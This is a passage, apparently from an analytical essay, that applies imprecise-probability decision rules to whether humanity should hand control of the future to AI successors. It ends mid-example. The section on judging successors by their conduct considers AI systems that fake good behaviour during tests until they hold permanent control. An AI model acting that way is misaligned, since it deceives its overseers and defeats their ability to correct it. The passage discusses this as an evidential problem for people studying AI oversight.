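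The alpha cut made no significant difference to winnings. Both gamblers with sets of priors did as well as the standard Bayesian on coins without an extreme bias, but worse on the most biased ones. In an earlier study, a method called Calibration, which bases its range of probabilities on confidence intervals, matched the standard Bayesian. Peden and colleagues conclude that anyone willing to accept the drawbacks of the alpha cut would do better with Calibration.

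They also found that the alpha cut has its own form of inertia. A gambler who starts in complete ignorance and sees only heads puts the probability of heads between 0.75 and 1 after the first toss, and still gives the same range after 200 tosses.

These results may not apply to Cattaneo's rule. In the formal appendix, the gambler discards estimates of the *next* toss that are less than three quarters of its highest estimate. Cattaneo's rule compares the probabilities that the priors gave to the tosses *already seen*. If each prior stands for one possible bias, 200 heads together eliminate every bias below 0.9986. The cutoff stays at 0.75 only if people apply Cattaneo's rule separately after every toss.

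Another of their criticisms does apply. With α at 0.75, a single toss that lands heads discards the hypothesis that the coin is fair, which gave heads a probability of only 0.5. A lower α solves this for coins, but in a lottery with enough tickets, one draw would still eliminate the hypothesis that the lottery is fair. This happens because the rule compares every prior with the best predictor, which may be a dogmatic prior that happened to be right. In the handover example with complete ignorance, the best predictor is the prior that was certain the successors would flourish.

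### Updating a confidence ranking

Hill (2021), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, applies a similar test to every set in a confidence ranking, but makes it easier to pass in the wider sets. Each set *C* has a threshold ρ(*C*), which gets lower as the sets get larger. On learning *E*, a person keeps the priors in *C* for which

*P*(*E*) ≥ ρ(*C*),

and updates them by Bayes' rule. If no prior in a set passes, she gives up that set and relies on the next wider one that has survivors. The idea is that when evidence conflicts with her beliefs, she should give up the ones she is less confident in first.

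The next table applies this to the three handover sets and the same favourable observation. The thresholds are invented.

| Level of confidence | Highest *p* before | Threshold | Highest *p* after | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 97 |
| medium | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 93 |
| high | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 32 |

Every prior meets the threshold here, so the extreme prior stays in the widest set and human control still wins at high confidence. If the threshold for that set were 0.2, priors above 0.875 would be excluded, the set's edge after updating would be about 0.44, and handover would win with a score of 56.

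A person can lose her best estimate when the evidence is unfavourable. Suppose the observation is instead nine times likelier if the future would be valueless. The prior at 0.2 gave this observation a probability of only 0.26, so it fails the low-confidence test. In the medium set, the priors from 0.25 to 0.4 pass, and updating moves them to between 0.75 and 0.86. She now uses that range at low confidence too. Standard Bayesian updating would have given her a precise estimate of 0.69, although the evidence had just shown that her old estimate was a poor guide.

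Hill's example of complete ignorance is a venture capitalist who knows nothing about a new drug and then sees it cure 75 of 100 patients. Under the standard rule, the probability of curing the next patient could still be anything from 0 to 1. A rival rule, maximum likelihood, keeps only the priors that best predicted the results and gives exactly 0.75, as it would after three cures in four patients. Hill's approach puts the two rules at opposite ends of one ranking, with the standard rule for conclusions that need the most confidence and maximum likelihood for those that need the least. In between, the investor might keep only the cure rates that made the results at least a hundredth as probable as the best-fitting rate did, which range from about 0.61 to 0.86.

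This overcomes inertia for ordinary decisions but not necessarily for the most serious ones. Hill accepts that people may behave as if they had learned nothing when the stakes are extremely high, and handover may well be such a case. His general rule allows a positive threshold even for the widest set, so a society could avoid this result. But he also assumes that learning changes only beliefs, not the stakes. Favorable evidence about the successors therefore can't lower the level of confidence that handover requires, and can affect the decision only by narrowing the set at that level.

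### Evidence that fits both answers

Both methods compare how well the priors predicted the evidence, so neither can remove any prior if they all predicted it equally well. Let *a* again be the probability that the successors would be unconscious. Suppose an AI talks convincingly about its feelings, and the probability of this is 0.9 whether or not it has any, because it learned from people who write about theirs. This behaviour then has a probability of 0.9 under both the prior with *a* at 0.95 and the prior with *a* at 0.05. The ratio is 1, and would still be 1 after another thousand conversations of the same kind, so no alpha cut removes either prior and updating leaves both unchanged. Hill's thresholds can't separate them either. Cattaneo (2009), in *The likelihood approach to statistics as a theory of imprecise probability*, describes this as having no information for discriminating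 between the priors.

Consciousness is a *latent* variable, meaning that nobody can observe it directly. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) identifies a condition under which people who start out nearly ignorant can't learn about such a variable. Cattaneo gives an example in which nine experiments produce seven reported successes. If the reports are always right, the standard rule puts the probability of success in a tenth experiment at 0.7 or more. If each report has any chance of being wrong, however small, the minimum falls to 0, because the set includes priors under which successes are so rare that all seven were probably errors. An alpha cut at 0.01 removes those priors and raises the minimum to about 0.73, even if one report in ten is wrong.

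The cut works in this example because most reports are right. If half of them were wrong, they would carry no information and no cut would help. Nobody knows the error rate of a machine's reports about its feelings, since measuring it would require checking the reports against the feelings.

Evidence that imitation couldn't explain would be better. Suppose a system that had never encountered a human description of experience began to describe one of its own. Suppose also that the probability of this was 0.2 if the system was conscious and 0.02 if it wasn't. The extreme prior, with *a* at 0.95, gives this evidence a probability of 0.029, and the prior with *a* at 0.05 gives it 0.191. The ratio is about 0.15, so a cut at 0.2 would remove the extreme prior.

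A sceptic could dispute those figures and put both probabilities at 0.2, because she thinks any system that monitors its own states would produce such descriptions, conscious or not. Her prior then predicts the evidence slightly better than the others do, so it survives with *a* still at 0.95. A prior includes an opinion about how an unconscious machine would behave, so a sceptic who expects one to behave much like a conscious machine is very hard to refute.

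Experiments on human brains might help indirectly by discrediting some theories of consciousness, but a theory that is right about brains could still be wrong about silicon chips. The existing evidence is weak. Shiller and colleagues found a ratio of 0.43 for the language models of 2024, so a cut below 0.43 would not remove even a prior that was certain either way.

### Judging successors by their conduct

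Conduct is better evidence about goals, because goals affect what a system does. Successors with worthless goals might neglect work they had agreed was valuable, or take resources for a pointless project. Good conduct could plausibly be nine times more likely from successors whose goals were worth something than from successors whose goals were worthless.

Evidence of that strength could change the decision at medium confidence. With the survey figures, the worst case in the medium set had *a* at 0.5 and *b*, the probability that conscious successors would have worthless goals, at 0.4, so handover scored 30. One such observation lowers *b* to about 0.07. If the conduct is not evidence about consciousness, *a* stays at 0.5 and handover's score rises to 47, which is higher than the score for human control. In the widest set, where *a* goes up to 0.98, no evidence about goals can raise the worst-case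 score above 2.

This evidence would be weaker if successors could pretend. Because people were judging them by their conduct, successors with worthless goals might behave well until they had permanent control. Suppose half of them would do this and would be indistinguishable from successors with good goals in every test. Good conduct in one test would then be only 1.8 times as likely from successors with good goals as from those with worthless goals. More tests of the same kind would expose the successors that weren't pretending, but the ratio for the combined evidence could never exceed 2, because the pretenders would do as well as successors with good goals. At best, *b* would fall from 0.4 to 0.25 and handover would score 37.5, still below human control. To do better, people would need evidence that successors couldn't fake, perhaps from inspecting how they choose their actions or from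 watching them when they had no reason to think they were being watched.

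## Do numerical weights do better than a ranking?

Hill's confidence ranking shows which priors have more support, but not how much more. Once a decision requires the widest set, a prior that almost everyone rejects counts as much as the best-supported one. Several rival models instead give each prior a numerical weight, so that a badly supported prior can stay in the calculation without determining the decision.

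Two priors are enough to compare these models. Handover is worth 80 on a central prior, with *p* at 0.2, and 5 on an extreme prior, with *p* at 0.95. Human control is worth 40 for certain. The models differ in how much weight the extreme prior must have before human control is the better choice.

### Dividing by confidence

Chateauneuf and Faro (2009), in *Ambiguity through confidence functions*, give every prior a confidence weight *w*(*P*) between 0 and 1, with at least one prior at 1. They discard priors whose weight is below a positive cut-off and score each option by

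*V*(*f*) = min EU_P(*f*) / *w*(*P*), taken over the remaining priors.

Dividing by a small weight gives a larger number, so a prior that people have little confidence in is less likely to supply the minimum. Suppose the central prior has a weight of 1. If the extreme prior has a weight of 0.5, handover scores 10 and loses. If its weight is 0.1, handover scores 50 and wins. The break-even weight is 5/40, or 0.125. Below 0.0625, the extreme prior has no effect, because 5 divided by its weight is more than 80.

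Moderately pessimistic priors need a much smaller discount. For handover to win, a prior at 0.7 can have a weight of up to 0.75, and a prior at 0.8 can have a weight of up to 0.5.

Weights don't solve the problem when *p* is close to 1. If *p* is 1, handover's expected utility is 0, and 0 divided by any weight is still 0. Someone who is sure that the future would be valueless can therefore block handover, however little confidence others have in that opinion, unless its weight falls below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01, every prior above 0.996 likewise either is excluded or blocks handover by itself, which is the all-or-nothing choice that the weights were supposed to avoid.

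The result also depends on where the utility scale starts. *On the Confidence Preferences Model* (Chateauneuf and Faro, 2011) sets the utility of the worst possible consequence at 0. If people add a future full of suffering to the scale at −100, they have to raise every utility by 100, even if neither option could lead to that future. Human control is then worth 140 and handover is worth 105 on the extreme prior, so the break-even weight rises from 0.125 to 0.75. It seems wrong that a catastrophe with no bearing on the choice should change the weight this much.

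### Adding a cost

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, add a number instead of dividing by one. Each prior has a cost *c*(*P*), which is 0 for at least one prior and higher for less plausible ones:

*V*(*f*) = min [EU_P(*f*) + *c*(*P*)], taken over all priors.

If the central prior has a cost of zero, the extreme prior blocks handover unless its cost is at least 35, because 5 + 35 = 40. A cost of 40 is enough to stop even a prior with *p* at 1 from blocking handover, so certainty causes no special difficulty. Plain maxmin is the case in which every prior has a cost of either zero or infinity.

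The costs are in units of utility, so if people only changed the units, multiplying every utility by 1,000, the costs would change too. But if the decision really became a thousand times bigger and the costs stayed the same, handover would be worth 5,000 on the extreme prior and human control 40,000, so the cost would have to be at least 35,000 for handover to be approved. In a smaller decision, the permanent transfer of a tenth of the future is worth 36.5 on the extreme prior, and a cost of 3.5 is enough. A society that gave this prior a cost of 10 would approve the small transfer and refuse the full one.

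The variational model assigns costs to priors, which has an effect similar to that of the cautiousness function in Hill's model. A cost can even explain why Hill's governor accepts a small bet on an urn and rejects one a thousand times larger. On the most pessimistic prior, the small bet is worth −$100 and the large one −$100,000. If that prior has a cost equivalent to $1,000, which is added to the value of each bet, the small bet scores $900 and the large one −$99,000, so he accepts the small bet and rejects the large one. Hill regards dependence on stakes as the feature that separates his approach from other alternatives to expected utility, but the variational model also depends on stakes to some extent.

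*Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca, 2024) compares the two numerical models. In the variational model, raising every outcome by the same amount leaves people's aversion to uncertainty unchanged, but multiplying the outcomes can increase it. In Chateauneuf and Faro's model, multiplying the outcomes makes no difference, because the 5 and the 40 grow together, but raising them all by the same amount can reduce the aversion. The experiments the paper cites don't clearly favour either model. When every outcome improved by the same amount, around 40% of subjects were unaffected and another 40% became less averse. When outcomes grew in proportion, almost half became less averse, which the variational model doesn't allow.

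The variational model also has the splitting problem. A penalty of 0.35 on the extreme prior is enough to stop it from blocking the transfer of a single hundredth of the future. People who gave it a penalty of 10 could therefore approve a hundred such transfers one at a time after refusing to make them all at once.

### Averaging with extra caution

Both of those models still look for a minimum. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, take an average over all the priors:

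*V*(*f*) = Σ *μ*(*P*) · φ(EU_P(*f*)), summed over all priors *P*.

Here *μ* is a probability distribution over the priors, so the weights add up to 1. The function φ represents caution. If its graph is a straight line, the model gives the same choices as a plain weighted average. If the graph flattens out as expected utility rises, a loss on one prior counts for more than an equal gain on another.

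Suppose φ is the natural logarithm and the extreme prior has weight *m*. Handover is at least as good as human control when

(1 − *m*) ln 80 + *m* ln 5 ≥ ln 40,

which is true as long as *m* is no more than 0.25. With a plain average, *m* could go up to 0.53.

With numerical weights, the number of priors that support a view can matter. If all priors have equal weight, adding one at 0.95 to the earlier 999 between 0.1 and 0.4 lowers the value of handover under the logarithmic rule only from 74.5 to 74.3. Each figure is the value of a certain outcome that would be as good as handover.

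But equal weights bring back the problem of how to count theories. With one optimistic theory and one pessimistic theory, the pessimistic one has a weight of 0.5, which is enough to block handover. If someone splits the optimistic theory into three versions, that weight falls to 0.25, and handover ties with human control. The same split would not change the result of a rule that uses the minimum across theories.

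The logarithm also falls without limit as expected utility approaches 0, so a prior with *p* = 1 blocks handover at any positive weight. Other choices of φ avoid this problem. The table gives the weight above which a prior blocks handover when the central prior has the remaining weight.

| Function φ | Prior at 0.95 | Prior at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (plain average) | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Square root | 0.39 | 0.29 |
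| Logarithm | 0.25 | 0 |
| −*e*^(−0.1*x*) | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The last function belongs to a family that Klibanoff and colleagues use for constant aversion to ambiguity. Replacing 0.1 with a larger number represents more caution, and as the number grows, the rule approaches plain maxmin. Experts could agree on the weights and still not know whether handover should go ahead, because that also depends on φ. Hill's ranking likewise needs a cautiousness function to settle the decision.

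### If the priors have weights, why not just average them?

Hill thinks this is the central question for the smooth model. Suppose the extreme prior has a weight of 0.3. The average *p* is then 0.425, and handover has an expected utility of 57.5, well above 40, but the logarithmic rule still rejects handover. Someone who can set the weight at 0.3 already has everything she needs to calculate a single probability, so it isn't obvious why she shouldn't use it. Most people would treat a 20% chance of a 50% chance of a prize as a 10% chance of the prize, but the smooth model allows them to treat the two differently. Critics compare this to being unable to multiply probabilities.

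Klibanoff and colleagues had already suggested an answer in a 2002 working paper with the same title. A manager might think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. That judgement is much less informed than knowing that a lottery has a 20% chance of paying out, so she may want to be more careful about relying on it. On this view, she treats the two probabilities differently because of where they came from, not because she can't multiply them correctly.

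Marinacci developed this reply in 2015 by distinguishing physical uncertainty, such as randomness in a mechanism, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about the mechanism. People may reasonably have different attitudes to the two. In the smooth model, the probabilities inside each prior represent physical uncertainty, and the weights on the priors represent epistemic uncertainty.

This reply is less convincing for handover. Whether a certain kind of machine can feel anything is not a matter of chance, so a prior with *p* at 0.95 is mostly an opinion. How the successors' goals turn out may involve some physical chance, but suppose it doesn't. On Marinacci's account, people should then apply φ directly to the utility of each outcome, and only the average *p* matters. With the square root, handover is the better choice if that average is below about 0.37. With the logarithm, any positive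 probability of a valueless future rules it out. In both cases, how much the experts disagree makes no difference if the average stays the same, even though their disagreement was the reason for using a set of priors.

Hill's further objection concerns which judgements belong to experts and which to policy makers. Klibanoff and colleagues want *μ* to represent beliefs and φ to represent tastes. Suppose that in one case experts are confident in a distribution *μ* that reflects only epistemic uncertainty, and in another they have little confidence in any distribution but give the same *μ* when pressed. The smooth model leads to the same decision in both cases because the experts have no way to report the difference in their confidence. If policy makers change φ to allow for this difference, they are making a judgement about evidence that should have come from the experts.

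The philosopher Richard Bradley avoids this conflict by interpreting φ as an attitude to objective chances. Hill points out that Bradley's version is then fully Bayesian about everything else, so it doesn't help when nobody can supply precise probabilities. A separate dispute concerns thought experiments that the economist Larry Epstein published in 2010. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012) replies that the model handles them naturally and still separates beliefs from tastes.

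### Comparing missed opportunities

All these rules judge handover by what it might deliver. Regret rules also count what people would miss by refusing it. An option's regret in a given state is the difference between its utility and that of the best option available in that state. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, multiply an option's expected regret on each prior by the prior's weight, and take the largest result:

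*R*(*f*) = max *w*(*P*) · Σ *P*(*s*) · [best utility in *s* − *u*(*f*(*s*))].

The best option is the one with the lowest *R*. The highest weight is always 1, and the weights need not add up to a fixed total, so any number of equally plausible priors can each have a weight of 1.

Choosing human control means missing 60 points if the successors would flourish, and choosing handover means losing 40 if their future would be valueless. The expected regret is therefore 40*p* for handover and 60(1 − *p*) for human control.

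| Prior | Regret of handover | Regret of human control |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.2 | 8 | 48 |
| *p* = 0.95 | 38 | 3 |

Even if both priors have full weight, the largest regret is 38 for handover and 48 for human control, so handover wins. Raising the extreme prior to certainty would raise handover's largest regret only to 40. The extreme prior can block handover only if it has full weight and the central prior's weight falls below 0.79.

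Handover wins even without any discount, because it has more to gain than to lose, so the weights aren't responsible for this result. The rule also gives extreme optimists a power they lack under maxmin. Suppose the best-supported prior has *p* at 0.7, where handover is worth only 30. The regrets are 28 for handover and 18 for human control. If somebody adds a prior at 0.1, where refusing handover has a regret of 54, handover wins unless that prior's weight is below about 0.52.

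Regret also depends on which options are available. Halpern and Leung illustrate this with a delivery robot that has fallen down the stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. It can carry on, go back for new ones, or stop to check how many have broken. Checking has the lowest regret. If the robot also has a fourth option with twice the gains and losses of carrying on, then carrying on has lower regret than checking, even though the new option is no better than carrying on in the worst case.

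The same can happen with handover. Suppose people could also commit everything to improving biological life, which would be worth 90 if the successors' future would be valueless and 0 if they would flourish. With both priors at full weight, the largest regrets are 85.5 for handover, 58 for human control and 80 for the new option. Human control now has the smallest of these, so adding an option that people reject has changed their choice to human control.

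The table compares the rules. Each rule gives the central prior either full weight or zero penalty, except the smooth model, which gives it all the remaining weight.

| Rule | When a prior at 0.95 blocks handover | When a prior at 1 blocks handover |
|---|---|---|
| Chateauneuf and Faro | weight above 0.125 | weight at or above the cut-off |
| Maccheroni and colleagues | cost below 35 | cost below 40 |
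| Klibanoff and colleagues, with a logarithm | weight above 0.25 | any positive weight |
| Halpern and Leung | never | never |

### Weights that learn

Numerical weights have a clearer advantage when evidence arrives. Halpern and Leung update each prior by Bayes' rule and multiply its weight by the probability the prior assigned to the evidence. They then rescale the weights so that the highest is 1 again. A prior that predicted badly loses influence gradually, so nobody has to choose a threshold for discarding it.

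The earlier observation is nine times as likely if the successors' future would be valuable. The central prior gave this observation a probability of 0.74, and the extreme prior gave it 0.14. If both priors began with full weight, the extreme prior's weight falls to 0.14/0.74, or about 0.19, and its *p* falls to 0.68. With these weights, the extreme prior gives 32/0.19, or about 170, in Chateauneuf and Faro's formula, so it no longer prevents handover, though it still would under plain maxmin.

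Halpern and Leung prove that neither the order nor the grouping of the evidence affects their weights, whereas both can matter for the alpha-cut rule. But they assume that the process producing the observations stays the same, as with repeated tosses of one coin. That may not hold for observations of today's AI systems if the successors would be very different. As with the other rules, evidence that is equally likely on both priors does not favor either one.

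### When every model may be wrong

So far the numbers have come from judgements about particular priors. Research on *model misspecification* starts from the possibility that no one has listed the right model, a possibility already familiar from theories of consciousness.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a special case of the variational model for this. People choose a reference prior *Q* and charge every other prior according to its *relative entropy*, a measure of how far it departs from *Q*:

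*c*(*P*) = λ Σ *P*(*s*) ln(*P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*)).

A high λ means that people trust the reference prior, because priors that depart from it get a large penalty. If the reference prior has *p* at 0.2, the penalty for the prior at 0.95 is 1.34λ. Handover beats human control if λ is above about 26. At that threshold, the lowest score comes from a prior at about 0.92, which nobody proposed. The formula also doesn't treat certainty as a special case, since the penalty for a prior at 1 is only 1.61λ.

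This is a sensible way to allow for unknown theories, but it has the same flaw as ordering hurricane models by distance. It gives a prior at 0.95 the same penalty however much support that prior has.

Later work allows for several reference models. In *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, Hansen and Miao (2018) combine caution about which model is right with caution about whether any of them is. In more recent versions, people can list the models they take seriously and penalize any other prior according to its distance from the nearest listed model. A well-supported pessimistic view can then go on the list and receive no penalty.

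The result then depends heavily on which models are on the list. If the list contains every model from 0.1 to 0.4, handover wins only if λ is above about 60, instead of 26. If it also contains a well-supported model at 0.7, handover scores no more than 30 at any λ. Fabbri and colleagues describe a more hopeful case, in which people can influence which model is true and so use the most favourable one as their reference. With a model at 0.1, handover then wins if λ is above about 18.

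Robust statistics offers a simpler method, called *ε-contamination*. People mix a central prior *P*₀ with any other prior *Q*, giving *Q* a share of ε:

(1 − ε)*P*₀ + ε*Q*.

Applying maxmin to all such mixtures gives handover a score of 80(1 − ε), because the worst *Q* assigns probability 1 to a valueless future. Handover has the highest score if ε is below 0.5. The set for a larger ε contains the sets for smaller ones, so, as Hill notes, the sets can form a confidence ranking. The cautiousness function would then determine ε, which the statistical method doesn't specify. But the sets still don't reflect how much support each *Q* has.

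### Where would the numbers come from?

Numbers can at least make the boundary of the credal set gradual. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, points out that our evidence is usually too vague to justify including one probability while excluding another that is almost the same. He proposes a *fuzzy credal set*, which gives each prior a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The prior at 0.95 might have a degree of 0.1, and the one at 0.951 a slightly lower degree. These degrees measure how fully a prior belongs to the set, not how likely it is to be correct. People would still need a decision rule to act on a fuzzy set.

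The philosopher Susanna Rinard objects that this only moves the sharp boundary, because someone still has to say where membership first rises above zero, and any answer seems arbitrary. Lyon replies that a fuzzy set is a useful but imperfect model, like a map reference for a mountain. That is a reasonable defence of the model as a description of belief, but it is less helpful for Chateauneuf and Faro's rule, where a tiny difference at the cut-off can decide whether handover scores 80 or 0.

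Hill's main practical objection is that an expert can rank her judgements much more easily than she can assign them degrees of confidence such as 0.7 and 0.6.

There is some evidence that people can do better than this suggests. Lyon asked 350 people 30 questions about future events, such as whether Egypt would release certain journalists by a given date. For each event, they gave a best guess and a lower and an upper probability. When he averaged the best guesses, giving more weight to people with narrower intervals reduced a standard measure of error by about 8% compared with equal weighting, so the widths of the intervals carried useful information about accuracy. But Lyon could check the outcomes within about a month, and researchers surveying people about machine consciousness could not test them this way.

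Another possibility is to infer the weights from people's choices, which Strzalecki shows how to do for Hansen and Sargent's version of the variational model. For handover, this risks being circular. In Chateauneuf and Faro's model, a prior's weight can be at most the lowest ratio, across all options, of an option's expected utility on that prior to the value the person gives that option. If she values handover at 40, the extreme prior's weight can be at most 5/40. That is the break-even weight, so asking for it is close to asking whether she supports handover. Inferring the weight from smaller choices instead requires assuming that she would use the same weight for a decision about the whole future.

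A person's choices also don't show whether her weights reflect belief or caution. Chateauneuf and Faro show that one person is more averse to uncertainty than another exactly when her highest possible weights are at least as large for every prior. A high weight on the extreme prior could therefore mean that she finds it plausible or that she is cautious. An observer could even infer doubt where there is none, because someone who maximises expected utility with *p* at 0.2 makes the same choices as a person whose weight on the extreme prior is 0.0625.

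*The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) partly solves the problem for the variational model. If utilities have upper and lower limits, several cost functions can fit the same choices. The lowest one describes the person's attitude to uncertainty, and the highest one shows which priors she treats as live. For example, if she applies maxmin to the priors from 0.1 to 0.4, her choices fit any cost of 55 or more for the prior at 0.95. The highest function makes that cost infinite, which shows that she isn't considering the prior. This identifies the live priors, but not how confident she is in each. If utilities have no limit in either direction, the two functions are the same, so they can't even separate her attitude to uncertainty from the set of priors she treats as live.

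Asking experts for the weights directly would avoid some of these problems, as it does for Hill's ranking, but the experts would need to know what the numbers meant. Suppose they were asked whether a prior is less than an eighth as credible as the central one. An eighth matters in Chateauneuf and Faro's model because dividing 5 by it gives 40, so a researcher who knew nothing about the value of handover or human control would have no reason to treat it as special, even though the question sounds like one about evidence. She could still say which of the two priors she found more credible.

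## What happens if the decision rule does not look only at the worst case?

An extreme prior can decide a choice only if somebody includes it in the set and the decision rule lets it override the other priors. Ranking the priors, updating them and giving them weights limit its power by changing how much each prior counts. People could also leave the set alone and change the rule. Suppose they keep every prior from *p* = 0.05 to *p* = 0.95, so that handover is worth between 95 and 5, and human control is still worth 40 for certain. Maxmin compares only the 5 with the 40, so it chooses human control.

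### Mixing the best and the worst

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring an option by a mixture of its best and worst results. *Alpha-maxmin* applies this idea to a set of priors. It gives a weight of α to the option's lowest expected utility and the remaining weight to its highest:

*V*(*f*) = α · min EU_P(*f*) + (1 − α) · max EU_P(*f*), taken over all priors *P* in *C*.

An α of 1 gives maxmin. Handover scores 5α + 95(1 − α), or 95 − 90α, which is more than 40 when α is below about 0.61. The extreme prior still matters, because without it handover would score at least 60 at any α. But it no longer determines the choice by itself, and making it more extreme has little effect. Extending the set to *p* = 1 would lower the threshold for α only to 0.58.

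Extreme optimists gain some of the power that extreme pessimists lose. Suppose every serious estimate of *p* lay between 0.65 and 0.95. Handover would then be worth at most 35 and would lose at any α. If people added one enthusiast who was certain that the successors would flourish, handover's highest score would rise to 100, and it would win at any α below 0.63. Under maxmin, adding an optimist can't make handover win. Giving extreme optimists this power is arguably worse than giving it to extreme pessimists, since a fringe pessimist can only keep humanity in control, while a fringe optimist could cause it to give up control for good.

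The verdict also depends on α, so its value needs to be justified. One half is the natural candidate because it treats optimism and pessimism alike. It also puts the score in the middle of the range, which minimises the score's largest possible distance from any expected utility there. Handover then scores 50 and wins. But treating the two ends alike makes sense only if they are about equally credible, and the rule cannot take their credibility into account. In this example, alpha-maxmin amounts to acting on a single prior at 0.05 + 0.9α, so an α of one half means acting as if *p* were 0.5, even if the best estimate is 0.2.

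Another approach is to infer α from people's other choices. Take someone who thinks that Ellsberg's urn B could hold anything from 25 to 75 red balls, and who values a bet on either colour at 40. If she follows alpha-maxmin, her α is 0.7, and handover then scores 32 and loses. But her bets would look the same if she followed maxmin and thought the urn held between 40 and 60 red balls. Hill mentions this ambiguity as a particular complication for alpha-maxmin. Even if she had a definite α for bets of $100, it isn't clear why it should govern decisions about the future of humanity.

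Governments could instead choose α openly, as a value judgement. They might say that a permanent mistake deserves more weight than a missed opportunity. That is a good reason to set α above one half, but not to prefer 0.65 to 0.6, and the verdict changes between those two values.

### From a veto to indecision

The unanimity rule ranks one option above another only if it does better under every prior in the set, without combining the priors into a score. It permits any option that no other option beats under every prior. Handover beats human control by 95 to 40 when *p* is 0.05 but loses by 5 to 40 when *p* is 0.95, so the rule ranks neither above the other and people may choose either.

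If the set ended at 0.4, handover would be the only permissible choice. Adding the extreme prior of 0.95 makes human control permissible too, so the rule no longer decides between them. Under maxmin, the same addition forced people to keep control.

Indecision is different from a tie. If the two options were tied, raising the value of human control from 40 to 41 would make it the better one. Here that increase leaves the choice undecided, because human control would have to be worth more than 95 to be better than handover, or less than 5 to be worse.

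The unanimity rule has one clear advantage over maxmin in that it compares both options on the same prior. When human control was also risky, maxmin on the widest set chose handover by 5 to 1.2. The unanimity rule would not recommend handover there if the set includes someone who is pessimistic about the successors but puts the chance of a human catastrophe at one third, because on her prior human control wins by 40 to 5.

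### Mogensen's argument about cluelessness

Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that the rule might leave people undecided about most attempts to improve the world. He considers a donor who wants to do as much good as possible and must choose between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation looks far better, since the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500 by distributing bed nets.

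But saving lives also has indirect effects. It might make the population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies have found conflicting results. A larger population might produce more inventions or do more damage to the environment. These effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and even a slight change matters enormously if the future is long. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

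Mogensen thinks the evidence about these effects is too weak to support precise probabilities, so the donor should have a set of priors. That set plausibly includes at least one prior on which the money does more good at Make-A-Wish. If so, the unanimity rule doesn't require her to prefer the malaria charity. He admits that he can't prove the set must be that wide and relies on intuition here. He doesn't insist on the rule either, and is inclined to believe that the usual advice to donors is right. He claims that nobody has a convincing decision theory that supports this advice without understating our uncertainty.

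In the donor's case, the long-run effects are side effects that outweigh the intended one. But a handover is made for the sake of its long-run effects, so people who were clueless about them would have no other basis for deciding.

Mogensen on balance prefers the unanimity rule to maxmin. He thinks rationality may permit people to act as if the worst estimate were correct, but surely doesn't require it. He also describes two weaknesses of the unanimity rule, and both affect handover.

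The rule can permit an option that is not the best on any prior. Suppose people can again commit everything to biological life, which is worth 90 if the successors' future would be valueless and 0 otherwise. Handover is then best when *p* is below about 0.53, and biological life is best when *p* is above that. Human control is never best, but it remains permissible because neither of the other options is better on every prior. This may not be a serious fault, since only human control has a guaranteed value, and many people reasonably prefer known odds.

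The unanimity rule's other weakness is that it can permit a series of choices that is worse on every prior than another available series. Mogensen takes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone is offered two bets on the same uncertain claim. One wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The other wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, but the rule can permit her to refuse both. Similarly, a government might abandon human control to prepare for handover, then change its mind and return to human control, losing 2 points in the process. The rule permits both steps because it ranks neither option above the other, but the government ends up with 38 points when it could have kept 40.

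### Should one dissenter be enough?

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2021) objects to the unanimity rule because it lets a single prior prevent a comparison, whatever the others imply. In the example of the two successor designs, the well-tested design was worth 72 and the less tested one 60 on a moderate prior, but they were worth 4.5 and 5 on the fringe prior. Under the unanimity rule, we therefore can't conclude that the well-tested design is better, even though it is only half a point worse on one far-fetched prior and 12 points better on the others.

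Lewis accepts that indecision would be reasonable if people had no idea which priors were more plausible, but he thinks they nearly always have some idea. He also points out that people know only vaguely which priors their own set contains, and the rule is very sensitive to exactly what it contains. Few people could say whether their set ends at *p* = 0.59, in which case handover is required, or at 0.61, in which case human control is permissible too.

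Some critics of the rule would therefore allow one option to be better than another *to a degree*. A simple measure, which runs from −1 to 1, takes the range of differences between two options and subtracts the share below zero from the share above it. Handover beats human control by up to 55 points and loses by up to 35, so about 61% of the range is above zero and 39% is below, and handover is better to a degree of 0.22. Moving the edge of the set from 0.59 to 0.61 lowers the degree only from 1 to 0.96.

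Defenders of unanimity reply that people have several priors only because they can't say which is more plausible, and that if they could, they should already have discarded the less plausible ones. On this view, an outlier is a prior that is far from the others, which doesn't show that it is less plausible. The critics answer that people can evidently tell plausible priors from absurd ones, and that it would be surprising if they could sort them into only those two groups.

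The critics seem right about that, but their measure doesn't use this ability. Like alpha-maxmin, it depends only on the two ends of the range, and the 61% is the same as the threshold for α. Adding a prior of 0.95 to a set that runs from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the degree from 1 to 0.18, whether a single person holds that prior or half of all consciousness researchers do. One suggested improvement is to add nested sets that show which priors have more support, as a confidence ranking does.

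To rank several options at once, the critics suggest a second measure, which compares the middle of each option's own range instead of the differences between options. Its awkward feature is that something neither option affects can change which of them it favours. Take priors with *p* at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, on which handover is worth 95, 50 and 5. The middle of its range is 50, so it beats human control at 40. Suppose the fate of a distant civilisation, which is the same whatever humanity does, is worth −20, 40 and 0 on those priors. Adding it to both options gives these totals:

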